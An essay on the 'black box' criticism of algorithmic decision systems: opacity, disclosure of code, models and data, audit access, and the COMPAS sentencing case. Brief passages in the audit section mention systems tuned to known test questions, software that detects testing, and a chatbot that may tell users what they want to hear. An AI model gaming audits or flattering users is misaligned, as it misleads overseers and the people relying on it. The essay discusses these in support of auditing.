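# The "black box" criticism of algorithms, and what access to data, code and models lets outsiders learn

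## Where the black-box criticism came from and what it claims

In engineering, a black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs. In public debate, the phrase has come to mean any decision system closed to scrutiny, and critics of automated decision-making apply it to the software that banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use to score people. They object that this software can determine whether someone gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit while nobody outside the organisation, and perhaps nobody inside it, can explain the result. They usually ask for disclosure, which may mean the data about the person, the program's source code (the instructions programmers write and can read), or the trained model, a file of learned numbers that many such programs now use to turn facts about a person into a score.

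### The metaphor before the criticism

The phrase "black box" comes from electrical engineering. An engineer is given a sealed box, applies any voltages he likes to its input terminals, reads the results at its output terminals, and works out what he can about the contents. According to Smith's *Against The Black Box*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby linked this engineering problem to the wider use of the term by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, which studies control and feedback in machines and animals. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gave the literal example of a secret, sealed bomb-sight that had gone wrong, which someone had to decide whether to repair or scrap without opening it. He thought a doctor faced the same problem with a patient whose brain damage had impaired speech, as did a child working a door handle.

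In Ashby's method, the experimenter sets the inputs, watches the outputs and records both. If the same input in the same state always leads to the same next state, the box behaves like a machine and the record yields a rule for predicting it. If not, the experimenter can look for a missing variable or settle for predicting averages. An outsider can learn only what is in the record or can be found by rearranging it, and the box's internal wiring can never be determined from the record. Ashby based this last point on the mathematician Claude Shannon's result that indefinitely many different networks of relays can produce any given behaviour.

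Ashby wanted to know what an outsider could and couldn't find out about a black box, and he wasn't complaining that it was closed. He assumed the outsider could try nearly every input as often as he liked, whereas someone whom a lender has refused once has only one result to learn from.

People soon began to worry that computers had become black boxes to their own makers, long before machine learning reached everyday life. An essay in Eurozine collects the early examples. Wiener warned in 1960 that people might understand what a machine was doing only when it was too late for criticism to matter. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher, pointed out in 1967 that several programmers now worked on one program and none of them understood the whole. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described decisions that rested on programs nobody understood any longer, so that "no one can know the criteria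 or the rules" behind them. One of his later examples, a simulation of the world economy called Globus, ran to about ten thousand lines of code, roughly a fifth the length of the average iPhone app in 2013. The essay concludes that machine learning did not end an earlier age of comprehensible software, which seems right.

Sociologists of science gave the phrase another meaning. In *Science in Action*, Latour (1987) borrowed it from the cyberneticians to describe things that people have stopped arguing about. In his example, a programmer at the Institut Pasteur in Paris uses a Data General computer to draw the double helix of DNA in October 1985. The computer works and the shape of DNA is in the textbook, so he has no reason to question either. Five years earlier, engineers were still struggling to debug a prototype of the computer, and in 1951 James Watson and Francis Crick could not yet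 say whether DNA had two strands or three. Latour "opened" the black boxes by going back to the time when people were still arguing about them.

In Latour's account, something becomes a black box when it works and people agree about it, even if nobody is hiding anything. The programmer in Paris, for example, can consult the user's manual. A credit score could be a black box in this sense even if the lender published the formula in a newspaper, as long as loan officers treated the score as settled and never asked how anyone came to trust it.

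The political theorist Langdon Winner doubted that opening the black box in this way revealed much about power. In "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993), he complained that sociologists reconstructed in detail how engineers and firms had arrived at a design but said little about how it affected people who had no part in the choice, or whether it was good for them. Much the same objection applies to algorithms. A government could publish the code and full history of a benefits program without addressing who decided to cut benefits.

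### Pasquale's *The Black Box Society*

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale used the metaphor to criticize three American industries: reputation (credit raters, data brokers and the like), internet search, and finance. He drew on both everyday meanings of "black box", the flight recorder and the machine with mysterious workings, to argue that firms collect ever more information about people while becoming harder for them to see into. He compared this to a one-way mirror. A bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the borrower will never learn exactly how the rater calculated it. An analytics firm may mark a worker as "high cost" without ever telling her.

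Pasquale described three ways of keeping information from outsiders. "Real" secrecy puts a barrier in front of the information, as a password does. Legal secrecy obliges people who know the information to keep it confidential, through trade-secret law or an employment contract. Obfuscation is used when secrecy has failed, as when a firm answers a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. He called the result opacity and defined it as "remediable incomprehensibility". The word "remediable" is important to his argument because it implies that somebody made the thing incomprehensible and somebody could undo it. For technology companies in particular, he thought complexity mattered less than secrecy.

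The reviewer David Auerbach disagreed, answering that even insiders could not control the effects of their algorithms and asking who had time to check hundreds of millions of classifications. In a 2016 essay for the London School of Economics, Pasquale replied that he distrusted talk of "infinitely complex" software because it served firms that wanted to escape regulation. He also argued that regulation could work even if the software was that complex. A regulator can check which data go into a credit-scoring formula, however complicated it is, and forbid the use of health records, for example. Lawmakers can restrict where firms use such systems and penalise results that harm some groups more than others. Pasquale conceded that proxies, which are variables that stand in for others, complicate this. A lender barred from using health records might still infer illness from someone's shopping.

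Pasquale wrote that the leaders of these industries aspire to make important decisions "without regulation, appeal, or explanation". He did not think disclosure alone would stop them. Financiers had responded to earlier disclosure rules by making their transactions more complicated, and he treated transparency as "an interim step on the road to intelligibility". He suggested that some deals should perhaps not be allowed if they are too complex to explain to outsiders.

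Pasquale could show from lawsuits, leaks and the 2008 financial crisis that firms hid things, and that some of what they hid was bad. But the secrecy he criticized also weakened his book, because it kept him from showing how often the hidden scores were wrong. He wrote that it was "anyone's guess" whether Google ranked websites in good faith or to its own advantage while the algorithm stayed secret.

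### Three claims that come apart

The black-box criticism makes three separate claims: that nobody can understand the system, that nobody can oversee the people responsible for it, and that the people it judges cannot contest the result. Critics often argue for one and conclude another, which is a mistake because each can be true while the other two are false.

People can oversee a system that nobody fully understands, as they do with aircraft. Since the 1960s, many planes have used electronics to pass the pilot's movements to the control surfaces. According to Eurozine, these systems are too complex for anyone to understand completely in a reasonable time. Engineers therefore duplicate them, with separate teams writing different software, partly for different hardware. In a system with three parts, two that agree can overrule the third. Similarly, if a bank's lending model were equally impenetrable,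 a regulator could still check its refusals by district every quarter, and a loan officer with authority to overrule the score could rehear anyone who objected. The bank would then be accountable for the model, and applicants could contest its decisions.

Suppose the bank then replaces the model with a checklist of five questions. Staff tell each refused applicant which answers counted and correct any mistakes on request. Everyone understands the system and can appeal. But if the bank doesn't release totals, regulators won't notice that the checklist turns away most applicants from one neighbourhood, and no single appeal will reveal it.

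People can be unable to contest a decision even when no computer is involved. Pasquale recalls that some conservative justices of the US Supreme Court argued that a government could grant a benefit on the explicit condition that it could end the benefit at any time without giving a reason. Under this "bitter with the sweet" doctrine, an office could have followed a one-line rule, under close supervision by a legislature, and still not have owed the recipient a hearing. The Court rejected the doctrine in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985).

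"Understand" is a loose word. It can mean that people can read the code, check whether the results are right, or retrace how the system reached one particular result. Anyone can check yesterday's weather forecast today without knowing how the meteorologists made it. A film recommendation is harder to check, because people may come to like what a service keeps showing them. Explanations of how a system reached a result can also be misleading. Eurozine gives the example of a 2016 research system that identified birds in photographs and added a sentence of explanation, such as that a bird was a Kentucky warbler because it was yellow with a black cheek patch. One program had picked the species without giving any explanation, and a second had then composed a plausible description to go with the name. This is harmless for bird-watchers, but a refused borrower given an explanation produced the same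 way might spend months disputing a reason that had played no part in the decision.

In *Toward other Hermeneutics*, published in The Hedgehog Review, the artist and researcher Kevin Hamilton wanted ways to stop unjust algorithms and accepted that some would require transparency. But he repeated a warning from the urban-studies scholar Dietmar Offenhuber that accountability does not always depend on transparency, and that putting access to information ahead of "answerability and enforcement" can defeat the purpose. Hamilton also admitted that scholars and activists, himself included, enjoy exposing what is hidden.

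### Burrell's kinds of opacity

Incomprehensibility has been analyzed the most closely of the three claims. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a sociologist who studies computing, described algorithms as opaque in the sense that someone who receives a classification from one rarely has "any concrete sense of how or why" it was reached. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) still starts from this definition. Burrell separated three causes of opacity that people had been treating as one: secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and mathematics of machine learning. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box* (2016) explains them plainly.

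Google's search ranking system is the standard example of a secret algorithm. A company can defend such secrecy by arguing that competitors would copy its formula and that people who knew it would game it, in Google's case by altering their websites to rank higher. Governments also use the gaming argument, for software that identifies likely tax cheats. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity almost by definition. Where full publication would do real damage, a government can have auditors examine the system on the public's behalf, much as regulators examine a new drug.

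Technical illiteracy would remain. If a welfare office posted its Python code online, most claimants would be unable to read it. Burrell's suggestions included specialist journalists who could explain it. Disclosure helps these claimants only through people who can get the code interpreted, but it helps quite a lot when, for example, a claimant's lawyer can consult a programmer.

Some programs are opaque even to their programmers. The film-rental company Netflix ran a public competition to improve its recommendations, and Chris Volinsky, who worked on a leading entry, said that his team's program had become a black box. Asked about this years later for the Eurozine essay, he explained that the final version combined more than 800 models and that there was "no way to comprehend that fully." Burrell attributed the difficulty to the amount of data, with billions of examples and thousands of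 properties for each, and to the way a learning program keeps changing its own rules as it trains. The resulting rules need not resemble reasons that a person would give.

Disclosure cannot remove this kind of opacity. Philosophical Disquisitions concludes that the only remedy is to redesign the system without the opaque part. That is too strong if the aim is oversight, as the aircraft example shows, but it may well be right if the aim is to give a refused applicant a true and usable reason. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* separates two questions, how a finished network gets from an input to an output and how training produced that network, and says that in one sense such networks "are not opaque at all". This is partly right, because anyone who has the learned numbers can repeat every multiplication and get the same output, but they still would not know why the network produced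 it.

Whole organisations can also become harder to follow. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) predicts that as offices adopt language models for administration, the models will replace steps that a person could once have examined, and managers will redesign the rest of the process around them. If so, clerks and the file notes they wrote may disappear, and releasing code would not recover the information those notes would have held.

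### What there is to disclose

The demand to "open the algorithm" is ambiguous because a scoring system has several parts, often kept in different places. The Eurozine essay describes a program with no learning in it, a Twitter bot that its writer built in 2008 and that had to recognise spammers. Anyone who read the bot's code would know the whole rule. It applied a series of yes-or-no tests to each account, such as whether more than 17 of its last 20 tweets contained a link. Each yes added a point, each no subtracted one, and the bot classed an account with three points as a spammer.

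With machine learning the programmer still chooses which facts might matter but leaves their relative importance open. The program tries out settings on examples with known answers and adjusts them when it gets the answers wrong. Suppose a lender's code does this:

score = *a* × income band − *b* × missed payments

It accepts an applicant whose score is 1 or more. The letters *a* and *b* are weights, the numbers that training fills in. An applicant in income band 6 has missed one payment. If training has produced *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2, the score is 3 − 2 = 1 and the lender accepts. If it has produced *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, the score is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and the lender refuses. The code and the applicant are the same in both cases, so someone who reads only the code can't tell which decision the system will make.

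The two sets of weights also produce different lending policies. One missed payment cancels out four income bands under the first set and two and a half under the second. An applicant in band 3 who has never missed a payment scores 1.5 under the first set and gets the loan, but scores only 0.6 under the second and is refused. The second lender rejects everyone below band 5, even those who have never missed a payment, and nobody could discover this by reading the code.

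| What the lender discloses | What it is in this example | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Band 6, one missed payment | Spot a wrong fact about the applicant |
| Source code | The formula with *a* and *b* left blank, and the pass mark of 1 | See which facts enter the score |
| Trained model | *a* = 0.5, *b* = 2 | Recompute any decision, with the code and the inputs |
| Training data | Income bands and missed payments of past borrowers | See whom the lender learned from and whom it left out |
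| Labels | "Repaid" or "defaulted" beside each past borrower | Question what the lender counts as a bad borrower |
| Outcome data | What later happened to the people it scored | Check whether the scores were right |

Labels usually come in the same file as the training data, but they need a separate entry because somebody had to decide what they mean. If a lender labels every payment a week late as a default, its model will predict more defaults than if it waits three months. Outcome data is also incomplete, because the lender finds out whether the people it accepted repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. The people it refused are also the most likely to complain.

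### Ways of getting at a system

Outsiders can also learn about a system by trying it out, without receiving any of these files. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies kinds of access by what an auditor may do.

Query access, which they call black-box access, lets the auditor submit invented inputs and study the outputs, as in Ashby's problem. It works very well on the lender's formula. If the lender returns the score and the outsider knows the form of the formula, two invented applicants reveal both weights. An applicant in band 1 with no missed payments scores *a*, and one in band 1 with one missed payment scores *a* − *b*. If the lender answers only yes or no, the outsider has to find where the answer changes. Under the first set of weights, an applicant with a clean record fails in band 1 and passes in band 2, so *a* must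 be at least 0.5 and less than 1. Further queries narrow the range but may never determine *a* exactly, since slightly different weights can produce identical decisions for every realistic applicant. Ashby made the same point about the wiring, and the difference hardly matters to the applicant.

The method works less well on real systems, which have far more than two inputs. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can try every possible input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their findings depend on those guesses. An auditor who can only send queries cannot tell whether a result came from the model or from a filter the company placed in front of it. A developer who knows the test questions in advance can also adjust the system to do well on them without fixing the underlying fault.

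With internal, or white-box, access, an auditor can read the trained model's weights, watch the intermediate values as the model processes a case, calculate how the output would shift if a number inside changed a little, and train the model further to see what else it can do. A company can also grant something in between, for example by letting auditors run whatever analysis they like on its own machines without letting them copy the model.

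Development records fall under what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers source code, documentation, training data, details of how the organisation uses the system, and the results of its own tests. In their scheme, an auditor can have complete internal access without any of this. An auditor of the lender in that position would know that *b* is 2 but could not learn that the past borrowers all came from a recession year, when missed payments were a worse sign than usual. Even good development records may lack outcome data, because it exists only after the organisation starts using the system, and sometimes nobody has collected it.

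There is money at stake in deciding which kind of access outsiders should have, and a good deal of lobbying over it. In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as input-output testing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google would be half right about the lender's formula. An outsider would learn more from a handful of queries than from the code, but would also learn from the code that there are two numbers to ask for.

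## The dispute over whether disclosure helps

Google had a business reason to steer regulators away from its source code, but many people with no commercial interest also doubt that publishing code does much good. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), a group of computer scientists and lawyers, made the best-known version of this argument in *Accountable Algorithms*. They thought legal scholars had spent twenty years asking for the wrong thing, because disclosing code often doesn't show that an organisation's decisions are fair, and the organisation can often show this while keeping its code secret.

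### Why the code may not be enough

One of their reasons is that code can leave the weights blank, as the lender's formula does. Their other reasons apply even to programs written by hand. No general method can determine for every program whether it will always behave in a given way, a limit that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. Analysts can still succeed with particular programs, especially those written to be easy to check.

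Someone who reads published code also can't tell whether the office actually ran it. A taxpayer picked for an audit may wonder whether the rule or an official chose her. Many American jurisdictions, for example, require officials to use only certified voting software, but officials under pressure to fix bugs or add features have often used uncertified updates. Some systems also learn from every case they process, so the published code is out of date as soon as it appears.

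Kroll and colleagues' main example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department offers 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. A computer puts each country's applicants in random order, and the department takes winners from the top. Programming errors and lax management made the initial results of the 2012 lottery incorrect. Some applicants also suspect that the government chooses the winners. This suspicion can expose winners to reprisals from people who think they secretly helped American agencies.

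Publishing the program wouldn't show whether the department drew the winners fairly. The program takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who ran it again would get different winners. The department could have run it many times and kept the list it liked best, and nobody could tell from the code. Publishing the applications would let people check more, but many applicants don't want anyone to know that they applied.

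But a lottery is an easy case, because Congress has set the rule and hardly anyone disputes it, so outsiders only need to check whether the department followed it. People turned down by a lender or a welfare office usually want to know whether the rule itself was any good.

### How an office could prove it followed its rule

Kroll and colleagues propose an alternative that starts with a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The office computes a short string and a key from the file containing its rule. It publishes the string, for example in a newspaper, before it sees any cases. The string reveals nothing about the file. If a court later orders the office to produce the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the string, and finding a different file that also matches is computationally infeasible.

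Suppose the lender commits in January to *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2. In March it refuses an applicant in income band 6 with one missed payment. A court that opens the envelope can recompute her score, get 1, and see that the lender broke its own rule.

The lender could still have sealed nonsense, or could refuse to open the envelope. A zero-knowledge proof addresses both problems by letting someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. The lender publishes separate commitments to the rule, the applicant's data and the result, along with a proof that applying the rule to the data gives the result. Anyone can check the proof without opening the envelopes. The lender could also have its program compute each score twice, with the applicant's gender reversed the second time, and prove that the two scores always agree.

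For the visa lottery, the department would commit to its software and to the applications, then generate all its random numbers from one starting value that it couldn't control. It might get part of this value by drawing balls at a public ceremony. Anyone with the files could then rerun the lottery and get the same winners. Kroll and colleagues admit that officials could still add invented applicants and give their places to friends. Preventing this would take further techniques from research on secure voting.

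These methods establish what their proponents call procedural regularity, meaning that the office fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. The proponents acknowledge that the rule may still be bad policy. A refused borrower would learn that the lender had treated her like everyone else, which is useful but doesn't help her much if the rule is bad. The gender test has a similar weakness, since a lender can pass it while relying on a proxy for gender. Designers also have to build these checks into a system from the start, so the checks do little for people whom existing systems already judge.

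The law review published a response defending the less elegant method of checking who gets turned away. Bias often comes from the society that produced the data rather than from the code, so certifying the code can't rule it out. Kroll and colleagues had reservations about such audits, partly because of *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a promotion exam after seeing the results by race. They worried that the case might stop an organisation from correcting a bias it had found. On the response's narrower reading, the city had taken something from identifiable people because of their race, which an organisation doesn't do when it revises its algorithm for future applicants.

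One of Kroll and colleagues' own examples supports the response. The law professor Ian Ayres studied negotiations over new cars and found that women and minorities got worse prices than white men even when everyone used the same bargaining strategy. A buyer can watch the whole negotiation without noticing anything wrong, but Ayres found the difference by comparing prices across buyers.

If Kroll and colleagues are right about code, people who obtain a working system's source code should learn little about particular decisions from the code alone. The response to them implies that the most damaging discoveries should come from comparing results.

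### Inscrutability as a choice

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, later argued against the claim that some systems are beyond understanding. Somebody built the system for a purpose and had reasons for deciding that it worked well enough to use. Outsiders can ask for those reasons without following every calculation. An advertising company may be unable to explain why one person saw a particular advertisement, but it knows what the system is for and measures how often people click. A lender's model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay, but a competent reviewer would reject the model because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy.

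He therefore wants disclosure to cover the whole design process, including who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected, and how they know the finished system meets the requirements. He calls it malpractice if an organisation can't answer these questions because it simply ran a learning program on some data.

Kroll's argument is convincing about whom to blame but less so about what an outsider can find out. He concedes that the people who need design information for a review generally can't get it, and that poorly documented development is "remarkably common". The advertising example is also weaker than it looks, because a company can know that its system makes money without knowing how it treats people. Still, his argument implies two testable claims, that reviewers should learn more from design records than from source code, and that a lack of such records should itself be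 a bad sign.

### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) challenged the assumption that being able to see a system is enough to know how it works and govern it. They listed ten limits of transparency. For someone judged by an algorithm, probably the most important is that disclosure can come without power. A claimant who proves that her score is wrong gains nothing if no official has to respond. Another limit is that people can see a system without understanding it. They often learn how something works by using and changing it, so an hour spent altering the inputs may teach someone more than reading the published file.

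They proposed looking across the system, at the people and institutions that make it work, rather than inside it. For the lender, this would include the clerk who types in the income band, the manager who sets the pass mark and the firm that sold the software. Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, cites them for the view that algorithms are not "neatly bounded technical objects" that someone only has to open. But the proposal is hard to turn into a demand. A court can order a company to hand over a file, but it is unclear what it would order a company to do so that people could look across the system.

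In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) adapts an account by the political scientist Mark Bovens and treats accountability as a social practice. Someone owes an explanation to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can demand it, judge it and impose consequences. Both sides have some shared idea of what counts as acceptable.

Her example is a collapsed bridge. Investigators find that a beam failed, then ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the engineer specified the wrong dimensions, the contractor installed it wrongly, or someone allowed too much weight onto the bridge. They can assign blame because each of these people had standards to meet. Algorithm designers have few agreed standards for choosing data or for deciding when a model is accurate enough, so reviewers could receive every file and still lack standards for judging them.

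Software also makes it easy for everyone to blame someone else. De Laat (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, recalls a warning from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum two decades earlier. She warned that so many people work on a system that each bears only a small share of the responsibility, and that they treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer when something goes wrong.

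However, disclosure may have to come before the forum exists. Johnson gives the example of residents who ask a factory what chemicals it is releasing into their water. The company refuses because no law requires it to answer. The residents' demand can still help create the expectation that companies should answer, and perhaps eventually a law. But if Johnson is right about established practices, the same documents should be far more useful where a judge or regulator can already act on them.

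### The case for public records

Defenders of disclosure can accept most of this. Pasquale had already pointed out that a regulator can check which data go into a formula, and forbid some of them, without understanding the rest. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* points out that many systems use decision trees and other fairly simple models, so opacity may be a smaller problem than people think.

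For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 public-records requests in 23 American states about six programs that governments used to make predictions. Almost no agency gave them enough to judge a program's fairness or the policy choices built into it. Some agencies made overly broad claims of trade secrecy, but a bigger obstacle was that agencies often had never created the records or had never obtained them from the company that built the program.

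Brauneis and Goodman thought that governments could usually be much more open without releasing code. They wanted agencies to write down what a program was supposed to predict, which data its developers had considered and left out, what policy choices they had made, and how well the program had done in tests. Kroll asked for something similar in the same year, but Brauneis and Goodman came to their view by filing requests and getting little back.

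In *Access to Algorithms* (2020), Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor, argued that other scholars had neglected freedom-of-information laws and the constitutional right of access to court proceedings. Technical audits don't replace these, because an auditor answers the questions in the contract, while a reporter or claimant with a right to the records can ask others, such as why an agency bought the program at all.

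The most serious objection to publication is still that people will game the system. How much this matters depends on the input, as Kroll and colleagues recognise. People can easily change some inputs to get a better result, but they can't so easily change their annual income, and they can't change their age at all. An agency that relies on this objection should be able to name the inputs that people could manipulate, and if it can't, the objection is probably just an excuse.

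### Queries or something more

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four things an outsider who can't get full access might ask for: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the trained model. They argue that only the trained model gives direct evidence about the system in use, because the same data, procedure or structure can produce many different models.

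The training procedure can still provide clues. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. Its own data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor with the formula could have asked Facebook to justify that weighting, but couldn't have worked out from the formula alone what would appear in people's feeds.

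Cen and Alur therefore want auditors to have at least query access to the trained model. This access takes few resources to provide and reveals few trade secrets. Auditors can reuse the same test after the developer changes the model, and they can try cases that haven't happened yet. This would be useful under New York City's Local Law 144, which since 2023 has required an independent audit of automated hiring tools for differences by sex and race. Auditors normally have to use records of real applicants. They aren't allowed to infer an applicant's race if the applicant didn't state it, so an employer could have thousands of records but too few usable ones. The auditor can then invent applicants, but the city's rules don't explain how, and different methods can give very different results.

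Casper and colleagues think auditors need more than queries, because queries are bad at finding rare failures. Suppose a system fails in one case out of 10,000 and an auditor tries 1,000 cases at random. She has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). With the model's weights, she can calculate which small changes to an input push the output towards a failure, and use that to guide her search.

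Internal access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. An auditor may worry that a chatbot tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. Asking it questions only gives her examples of its answers. With internal access, she can test whether the model's intermediate values distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, she has better reason to think the chatbot will treat both groups alike, though Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are still imperfect.

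They are also sceptical of explanations that outsiders build from queries. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context. Socio-Technical Perspectives on Structural Causal Models* describes the opposing view, that statistical analysis of inputs and outputs can produce simple rules that explain a decision, even if the internal workings stay undisclosed. Casper and colleagues reply that such explanations often mislead because they fail to identify which inputs caused the output. For example, if most borrowers in one district have missed payments, a rule about the district may fit the refusals quite well even though the lender never looked at addresses.

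Cen and Alur go too far in claiming that the results of querying a system are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it would behave in practice. Volkswagen designed engine software to defeat emissions tests. A lender could give an auditor a well-behaved model and use another on its customers. A cryptographic commitment would expose the lender's swap, but it wouldn't expose software that detects when it is being tested. Somebody has to look inside the system or watch it in ordinary use to find that. Volkswagen's cheating first came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured its cars' emissions on the road and found them far above the laboratory results.

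The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. But they think full access is often unnecessary, because an auditor with many systems to check can't design a new audit for each. Casper and colleagues think developers could safely allow much more access, for example by having auditors work on their premises. They compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

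Most of Casper and colleagues' evidence comes from image and language models, which can fail on inputs that nobody would think to try. Querying should work much better on a score calculated from a dozen inputs.

### Whether people understand a model they can see

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's workings helps the people who use it. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model's predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw its formula, including the weights, while others saw only the prediction. The models were otherwise functionally identical.

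Participants who saw the two-fact formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. Those who saw a formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as an inflated price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, since people focused on the weights may have paid less attention to the odd apartment.

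A claimant appealing a refused benefit, with a lawyer and a month to prepare, has more reason and more time to study the formula than someone pricing apartments in an online experiment. The result applies more directly to the clerk who is supposed to catch the program's mistakes, since showing her the formula might make her worse at it. Kroll also warns that people tend to believe answers that come from a machine, and that a plausible explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. These dangers are a problem for those who want agencies to use models simple enough to read, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin does, although a simple formula at least lets a claimant recompute her own score.

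### The comparison with human judgment

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether critics hold algorithms to a double standard, since human decisions are opaque too. Officials can't inspect their own brains, and the reasons they give may not be the ones that led to their decisions. We usually accept reasons from officials that other people can examine and dispute, and Zerilli and colleagues thought we should ask for much the same from algorithms. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, which concerns the triage of battlefield casualties, also recognises the double standard and recommends transparency suited to the task for both humans and machines.

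Some people take the comparison further and argue that if we trust human minds without understanding them, we needn't fear AI. Berjon, in *Fear the Black Box*, criticises one such argument as overconfident. We don't simply trust officials, but let people question them and appeal their decisions to a higher authority. A faulty program can also make the same mistake in every office at once, whereas a prejudiced clerk does harm in one. As Johnson points out, an algorithm can't answer questions about its conduct or face consequences, so a person has to do so in its place.

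Algorithms can be easier to audit than people. Cen and Alur imagine auditing a company's human recruiters for discrimination. The auditor would have to gather all the recruiters and ask them to judge a set of applications as they normally would. This would be slow and expensive, and the recruiters could hide their real preferences. An auditor can send a program a thousand applications overnight. The opacity of human beings is therefore a poor excuse for keeping a program closed. A company that replaces its recruiters with software and lets nobody test it gives up one of the few clear advantages of the change.

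## COMPAS: a secret risk score tested through its inputs and outputs

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that American courts, jails and parole boards use to estimate how likely people are to commit another crime. It is the best-known test of the idea, implied by the response to Kroll and colleagues, that outsiders would learn most by comparing results. Northpointe, now known as equivant, sells COMPAS and treats the formula as a trade secret, an example of the first of Burrell's causes of opacity. Reporters and researchers have obtained people's scores and later arrest records, but never the formula's weights.

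### What COMPAS asks

Staff fill in a questionnaire of 137 items, partly from the person's criminal file and partly from an interview. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the questions include whether the person's parents ever went to jail or prison and how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs. The software calculates a raw score for each of several risks, such as committing any new crime or a violent one. It then compares each raw score with those of a reference group and converts it to a number from 1 to 10. An 8 means that the person scored higher than about 70 per cent of the group, not that they have an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

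Northpointe designed COMPAS for corrections staff, who use it to plan supervision and treatment. Many of its questions serve only to identify needs such as housing or help with addiction. Judges started using the scores later. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012, and the scores then began to appear in the reports that judges read before sentencing.

### What Loomis asked to see

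*Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) recounts the case of Eric Loomis. Police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested him in February 2013 after someone fired a sawn-off shotgun at a house. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

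Loomis appealed, arguing that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and that he couldn't check his scores without seeing how COMPAS weighed the facts about him. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that he had this right but ruled against him. His report listed 21 questions with their answers, including that he had 12 previous arrests, and he could have corrected any mistakes. The trial judge had seen the same report as Loomis. Loomis had also been free to argue that other facts made the scores misleading.

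This didn't answer his complaint. Loomis could confirm the 12 arrests, but he wanted to know how much they had added to his score.

The justices themselves couldn't find out much about COMPAS. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state's lawyers thought it only compared men with other men, and no one could settle the matter because the formula was secret. The court allowed the use of gender anyway, because it seemed to make predictions more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's request to file a brief, which she considered a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get."

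The court required warnings instead of disclosure. Any report containing a COMPAS score must now include warnings that Northpointe has withheld its method and didn't develop the scores for sentencing, and that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals. It must also note that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population. A judge can learn from these warnings that a score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction.

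The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges may still consider the scores, along with other evidence, when deciding whether supervision outside prison would be safe and effective. It's hard to see how a judge could keep these two decisions separate.

Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. If that is true, seeing the formula wouldn't have helped Loomis, but the judge was defending his own sentence, so his account may not be reliable.

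### What ProPublica learned from arrest records

In May 2016, while the appeal was pending, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. It contrasted two people whom the county had scored. Brisha Borden, a black teenager with a high score, had no new charges two years later. Vernon Prater, a white man with a low score, was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. Two cases prove very little, but the reporters had thousands more.

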